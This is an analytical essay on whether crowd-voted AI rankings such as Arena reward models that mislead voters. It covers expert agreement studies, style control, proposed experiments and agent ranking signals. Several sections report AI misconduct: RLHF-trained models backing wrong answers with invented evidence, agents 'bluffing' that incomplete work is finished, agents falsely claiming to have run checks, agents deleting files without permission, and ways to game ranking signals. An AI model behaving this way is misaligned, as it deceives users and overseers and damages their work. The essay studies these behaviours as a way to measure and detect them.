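Published checks of Arena votes can seem to show a steady decline in how often reviewers agree with voters. Experts agreed with voters in 72% to 83% of battles in Chiang et al. and 68% in Miroyan et al., while Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and agreed with only 48%. Models became much stronger over this period, so the figures could be read as evidence that voters can no longer judge them.

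The three figures aren't comparable. Chiang and colleagues used battles between very unequal models, which are easier to judge, and Miroyan and colleagues studied models that search the web. Surge AI, which sells expert evaluations, doesn't say who judged the votes, how it selected the votes or how it counted ties. If it selected them at random and counted only votes for a winner, the voters did slightly worse than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the other checks.

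Surge AI gives a clear example of a wrong answer that won. A user asked about cake pans, and the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. But anyone could catch this mistake by measuring the pans, and the argument that the gap is widening depends on subtler errors.

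*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares experts and lay people more carefully. Its main data set, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two paid crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. In 2,885 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Jha considers this a minimum, because comparisons on which each group agrees internally tend to be easy.

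Jha also checked whether experts and the crowd disagreed more when the two models were close in quality. They did not. Across all the comparisons, the rate at which their majority verdicts differed was nearly flat, at 48.1% for the most closely matched third of model pairs, 50.3% for the middle third and 51.4% for the most unequal third. These figures are much higher partly because they include comparisons on which members of the same group disagreed.

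However, two closely matched models can both be weak, and Jha did not separate those pairs from pairs of strong models. The experts' verdicts also can't be used to measure correctness, because the two experts disagreed about half the time and were giving their preferences rather than checking facts.

Replacing the crowd with experts left the order of the six models unchanged, but Jha calculates that a longer ranking would be much less stable. The difference between two models' changes in win rate had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. With changes of that size, the probability that at least one model would move is 28% in a ranking of six models, 86% with ten and 99.97% with twenty.

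Near a score of 50%, 2.6 percentage points correspond to about 18 rating points, more than half the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena. So experts would probably rank Arena's leading models differently even if they disagreed with the crowd no more about those models than about others. This calculation assumes that the changes for different models are independent, and it is based on only six models.

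AI judges are also a poor substitute for experts in this kind of study. Jha tested three, and all agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A researcher who used them in place of experts would probably underestimate how far the crowd departs from expert opinion.

The mathematical questions that Jung and colleagues selected from Arena come closest to a direct test because they have definite answers. Jung and colleagues did not break down their 74% figure for correct choices by model strength, and their fewer than 500 battles would allow only a rough comparison. With 250 battles in each group, the rates for strong and weak models would have to differ by about eight percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

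## What can these rankings show about rater exploitation?

Suppose a model is rated 1,480 without style control and 1,450 with it. Its answers are probably longer or more heavily formatted than its opponents', and the 30-point drop estimates how much of its rating is associated with that difference. The drop doesn't show why people voted for such answers, or whether they would still vote for them if they knew which answer was correct.

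### Four explanations for the same fall

Voters may prefer a model's long, formatted answers because the formatting is useful, as when headings help them find the line they need, or because the extra length adds content they want. The length and formatting may also mislead voters by making a wrong answer look careful. The developer may have tuned the model to win votes, which would explain why its answers are long and formatted but not why voters prefer them, so tuning is compatible with any of the other explanations.

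The explanations predict different results if someone changes the answers or gives voters more information:

| Explanation | Remove the formatting, keep the words | Replace the extra content with padding | Tell voters which answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful form | Model loses votes | Little change | Most voters keep their choice |
| Real content | Little change | Model loses votes | Most voters keep their choice |
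| Misled voters | Model loses votes if formatting misled them | Little change if length misled them | Many voters switch |
| Tuning to votes | Depends on what the training rewarded | Depends on what the training rewarded | Depends on what the training rewarded |

Ordinary vote data contain none of these changes, but they allow some partial tests. If formatting helps people find information, it should affect votes more for explanations than for translations, and Zilinskas and colleagues found that pattern for bold text on Compar:IA. But bold text might also make a wrong explanation look more authoritative. Bold text was less strongly linked to winning in longer conversations, but this is just as ambiguous, since people could also have had time to look past a good first impression.

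Arena's factuality audit would allow a better test of whether length carries content. The regression could include the numbers of true and false claims in each answer:

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + style terms + t × extra true claims + f × extra false claims

"Extra" means the number in A's answer minus the number in B's. If the length coefficient fell close to zero with these terms included, most of the apparent effect of length would come from the claims that long answers contain. If f were positive, answers with more false claims would tend to win even against answers with the same number of true ones. That wouldn't prove that voters believed the false claims, because specific details may also make an answer livelier to read. But it would be a warning sign that the ratings alone can't provide.

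Tuning is easiest to detect when the tuned and untuned versions of a model are both in the ranking, as eventually happened with Llama 4 Maverick. Training on votes can raise a model's rank. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on five million of its users' votes, combined with explicit quality criteria, which took FLUX.2-dev to second place in its text-to-image ranking. Appeal is a large part of a picture's quality, but a similar rise for answers to factual questions could come from better explanations or from more convincing mistakes.

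Votes alone can't show whether rater exploitation occurred. For example, in 100 of 1,000 hypothetical battles, the longer answer is wrong and the shorter one is right.

| | Voters notice most errors | Voters miss most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wins for the longer answer when only it is wrong (100 battles) | 20 | 80 |
| Wins for the longer answer in all other battles (900 battles) | 540 | 480 |
| Total wins for the longer answer | 560 | 560 |

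The regression gives the same length coefficient and adjusted ratings in both cases if the models and length differences are the same. Anyone who knew which 100 answers were wrong could tell the two cases apart.

### Misleading voters without losing points

Style control doesn't measure confident false claims, so a model can also mislead voters and keep its rating. Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. Model A replies, "It was probably 1869, but I'm not certain." Model B incorrectly replies, "It was 1871, as the canal company's records confirm." If B wins 60% of decisive votes with answers like this, it leads A by about 70 points. Style control leaves the whole lead in place because the answers are equally long and neither has any formatting.

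Style control could even help B, because a bluffing model may state its false answer in one line where an honest model would add caveats. If B's answers were one standard deviation shorter than A's, style control would raise B by about 43 points relative to A, using LMSYS's 2024 length coefficient.

A fall under style control is therefore not evidence that a model exploits voters, and a stable rating is not evidence that it doesn't.

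Arena makes a related point when it explains how its factuality ranking differs from style control. Its "deeper worry" is that a stylish answer will hide errors, and it presents the audit as a way to look for those errors directly instead of treating style as a proxy for them.

The audit is a better tool for this, but a low factuality score doesn't show that a model misled anyone. Voters may have noticed its false claims and voted against it, or they may have liked its tone and not cared about the claims. Showing exploitation requires evidence that links the false claims to the votes, which a separate score for each model doesn't provide.

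### Experiments that know where the errors are

Researchers can look for that link by using answers whose errors they already know. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer more or less assertively, then compared the errors marked by crowdworkers with those marked by experts. The crowdworkers were more likely to overlook factual errors when the answers were assertive.

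Telling a model to sound assertive can also change what it claims, so the assertive answers may have contained different errors from the cautious ones. The comparison with experts partly addresses this by measuring how many of the errors in each kind of answer the crowd missed. But the errors in the assertive answers may still have been harder to find, whatever the tone.

In their study of deliberately flawed answers, described earlier, Wu and Aji asked evaluators for an overall choice and also for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Judging these separately improved an AI evaluator's judgements, especially on accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers had noticed the errors but cared more about completeness, their accuracy judgements should have reflected the errors. Many of them probably didn't penalise the errors because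 they hadn't noticed them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment most relevant to the worry about training on votes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people are expected to rate highly. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after this training, using two kinds of task with known solutions: programming problems and questions about long passages. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

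After the training, the models convinced people more often but did not solve the tasks better. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept as correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, they had learned to support wrong answers on the reading questions with selective or invented evidence. Some of their faulty programs passed all the tests that the evaluators wrote.

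A higher false positive rate can mean either that people have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or that they approve answers more readily in general. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose people at first accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Their d′ is 0.52 + 0.25, or about 0.78. If they later accept 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, their d′ is 1.04 − 0.25, which is again about 0.78. The false positive rate has risen by 20 points, although people can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before. More wrong answers would also get through if people became worse at spotting errors, but the remedy might be different. People who have become too trusting may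 need only a warning, whereas people who can no longer see the errors need help with checking.

These experiments show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it decides a vote on Arena. The models were far weaker than today's. Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged one answer at a time under a time limit, while an Arena voter sees two answers and may notice that they disagree. People also aren't swayed by every feature that training encourages. Bharadwaj and colleagues found differences between people and reward models, so a model could learn habits in training that the reward model scores more highly than any voter would.

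### A test that could separate the explanations

A decisive test would combine known errors with random changes of form, and would include models from weak to frontier. An independent benchmark should determine which models count as strong, because sorting them by votes would bring back the statistical traps described earlier. The test could work like this:

1. Take questions with settled answers from real battles, and choose one correct answer to each as a fixed opponent.
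2. Collect wrong answers to the same questions from weak, middling and frontier models. Also take correct answers from each of these models and plant the same error in all of them.
3. Prepare several versions of every wrong answer: plain, formatted with the same words, and padded with sentences that add no new claim.
4. Show the versions at random to ordinary voters, and have experts judge the same pairs with time to check.
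5. Tell the ordinary voters which answer is correct and let them vote again.

Because the opponent is fixed, only the wrong answer varies. Planted errors keep the mistake the same, so any difference between weak and frontier models must come from the text around it. The models' own errors would instead show whether frontier models make mistakes that are harder to notice.

For the formatted and plain versions, a suitable regression would be

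log-odds that a voter picks the wrong answer = q + m × capability + s × formatting + k × capability × formatting

where q is a constant for each question. A positive m would mean that voters pick wrong answers from stronger models more often. A positive s would mean that formatting wins votes for wrong answers, and a positive k that it does so more for stronger models.

These invented results would support the claim that the problem grows towards the frontier:

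| Share of voters who pick the wrong answer | Weak models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 25% | 35% |
| Formatted version | 29% | 47% |
| Formatted version, second vote after learning the correct answer | 10% | 10% |

Formatting adds 4 percentage points for weak models and 12 for frontier models. The second vote shows that most people who chose a wrong answer would not have done so knowingly. None of the figures exceeds 50%, but because the changes were random, they don't need to in order to show that formatting affects votes. People who guess will split their votes evenly whether or not the answer has headings, so guessing can't explain the effect.

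If voters kept choosing the formatted answers after learning that they were wrong, the better explanation would be that they valued form over correctness. If added explanation won votes but padding did not, longer answers would be winning because of their content. The experts' choices would show whether careful checking removes the effect. If the experts also picked formatted wrong answers more often, either the checking was too hard even for them or the error was too minor to matter.

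The results would count against widening if, in every version, voters picked frontier models' wrong answers no more often than weak models', and the uncertainty intervals were narrow enough to rule out an important increase. Finding no significant difference in a few hundred votes wouldn't be enough. If the rate increased for the models' own errors but not for planted ones, that intermediate result would suggest that frontier models make mistakes that are harder to spot, but that their prose doesn't make a given mistake any harder to notice.

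The test would not need many votes by Arena's standards. About 1,100 votes in each of the four groups, or roughly 4,400 in total, would give it an 80% chance of detecting the eight-point difference between the formatting effects in the example. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many votes. Repeated votes on the same questions are not fully independent, so the test would need somewhat more votes than these estimates, and the padded versions and planted errors would need additional votes.

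Choosing the voters is the harder problem. Showing planted errors to someone asking about a medicine or a court deadline could do harm, even if the site corrected the answer afterwards. Using recruited volunteers would avoid this, but they would be judging answers to other people's questions and might care less about them. A site could use volunteers for risky subjects and its ordinary users for harmless ones, such as the opening date of a canal.

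### Agent Arena: what people do instead of how they vote

In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a ranking that doesn't use votes between two answers. Users give a single AI agent a job, such as fixing a program or writing a financial report, and the agent works through it in many steps. The site draws the agent's main model at random and records what happens. The ranking began with five signals:

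| Signal | What counts | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | The user |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether messages of praise outnumber complaints | The user |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after a correction | The user |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needs after one fails through its own mistake | The computer's response |
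| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | The computer's response |

(Bash is a program for controlling a computer with typed commands.)

For each signal, the software estimates how much better the results are with a given model than with one picked uniformly at random. It gives more weight to sessions with models that the site rarely picks. Suppose users approve 70% of tasks with model A, 60% with B and 50% with C. The average is 60%, so A's effect is +10 percentage points, B's is zero and C's is −10. The software then averages the rankings for the five signals.

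Because the site assigns models at random, a large and lasting difference in approval must come from the models and not from who chose them. But random assignment doesn't show how a model earned approval. If an agent falsely reports that it has finished and tested a program, and a user who believes it clicks "approve", the false report raises the model's estimated effect.

Users can easily miss such a report. In one week, the agents wrote about 1,000 lines of code per coding session, which few people will have read in full. Arena found that some agents left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". It says bluffing is rarer than openly incomplete work but more consequential. None of the five original signals penalised bluffing directly, and three could reward it if the user believed the work was complete.

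The two technical signals are harder to influence through persuasion, because a well-written message doesn't make a failed command succeed. They are also much narrower, because only 41% of the sessions that week used bash, and a program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong result.

Arena has since revised two of the signals, and both changes are relevant to errors that users miss. Steerability originally counted only what happened after a correction. Arena explained on 30 September that this gave careless models more chances to pass and no credit to models that needed fewer corrections. The new score covers every turn that Arena can judge. This is fairer to good models, but users don't correct errors they miss. To the extent that the score relies on users' reactions, a missed error used to have no effect and may now count as a success.

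On 12 October, Arena replaced bash recovery with bash reliability, which measures failures per command. Earlier, simple rules had sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a failure, and had missed errors inside chains of commands. A language model now judges the purpose, outcome and cause of each failure. This is probably more accurate, but it relies on the model's judgement instead of fixed rules. Developers could also optimise for the new formula, because an agent could lower its failure rate by adding easy commands that always work.

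Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows how much the choice of signals can matter. On 22 November, it covered 69 models and about 1.06 million sessions, using four signals: task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 5.5 by 107 points on the index but by only four points on task completion, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 was ahead of both, so most of Fable's lead probably comes from the other signals. Fable may make fewer errors with commands, or users may praise it more. Only the first would be independent of the impression it makes on users.

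### The Arena Alignment Index

The Arena Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, comes closer to measuring exploitation because it counts misleading behaviour directly. The failures it covers include unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena compared 27 models in 90,000 sessions and found cases of agents deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks they hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models.

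An agent's session is better suited to this kind of check than an ordinary chat, because it leaves a record of commands. If the agent reports that it ran the tests and the record contains no test, the report is false, whatever the user thought of it. Other failures require more interpretation. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder may or may not want it to delete old drafts. A language model judging such cases can make mistakes and might be lenient towards agents that explain themselves well.

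Rare failures are also difficult to compare. If the 90,000 sessions were split equally, each model would have about 3,300. If a failure occurred in 1% of a model's sessions, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points, and the margin on the difference between two such models would be about half a point. The index could then distinguish a rate of 1% from 2%, but not from 1.2%.

Arena reports that alignment has improved across generations of models, which is evidence against the idea that agents simply become more misleading as they become more capable. But it doesn't show whether users have become more or less likely to believe the remaining false reports. If a newer agent made half as many false reports but users believed them twice as often, it would deceive the same number of users.

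Arena could investigate this by combining the index with its approval buttons. For each model, it could compare how often users approved tasks that the agent falsely presented as complete with how often they approved tasks where the agent admitted that something was missing. If false reports raised approval more for frontier models than for weak ones on tasks of similar difficulty, that would be much more direct evidence of growing exploitation than any change in a style-adjusted rating. The comparison would still need care, because agents may misreport most often when little is missing, and users might approve those tasks even if they knew the work was incomplete.
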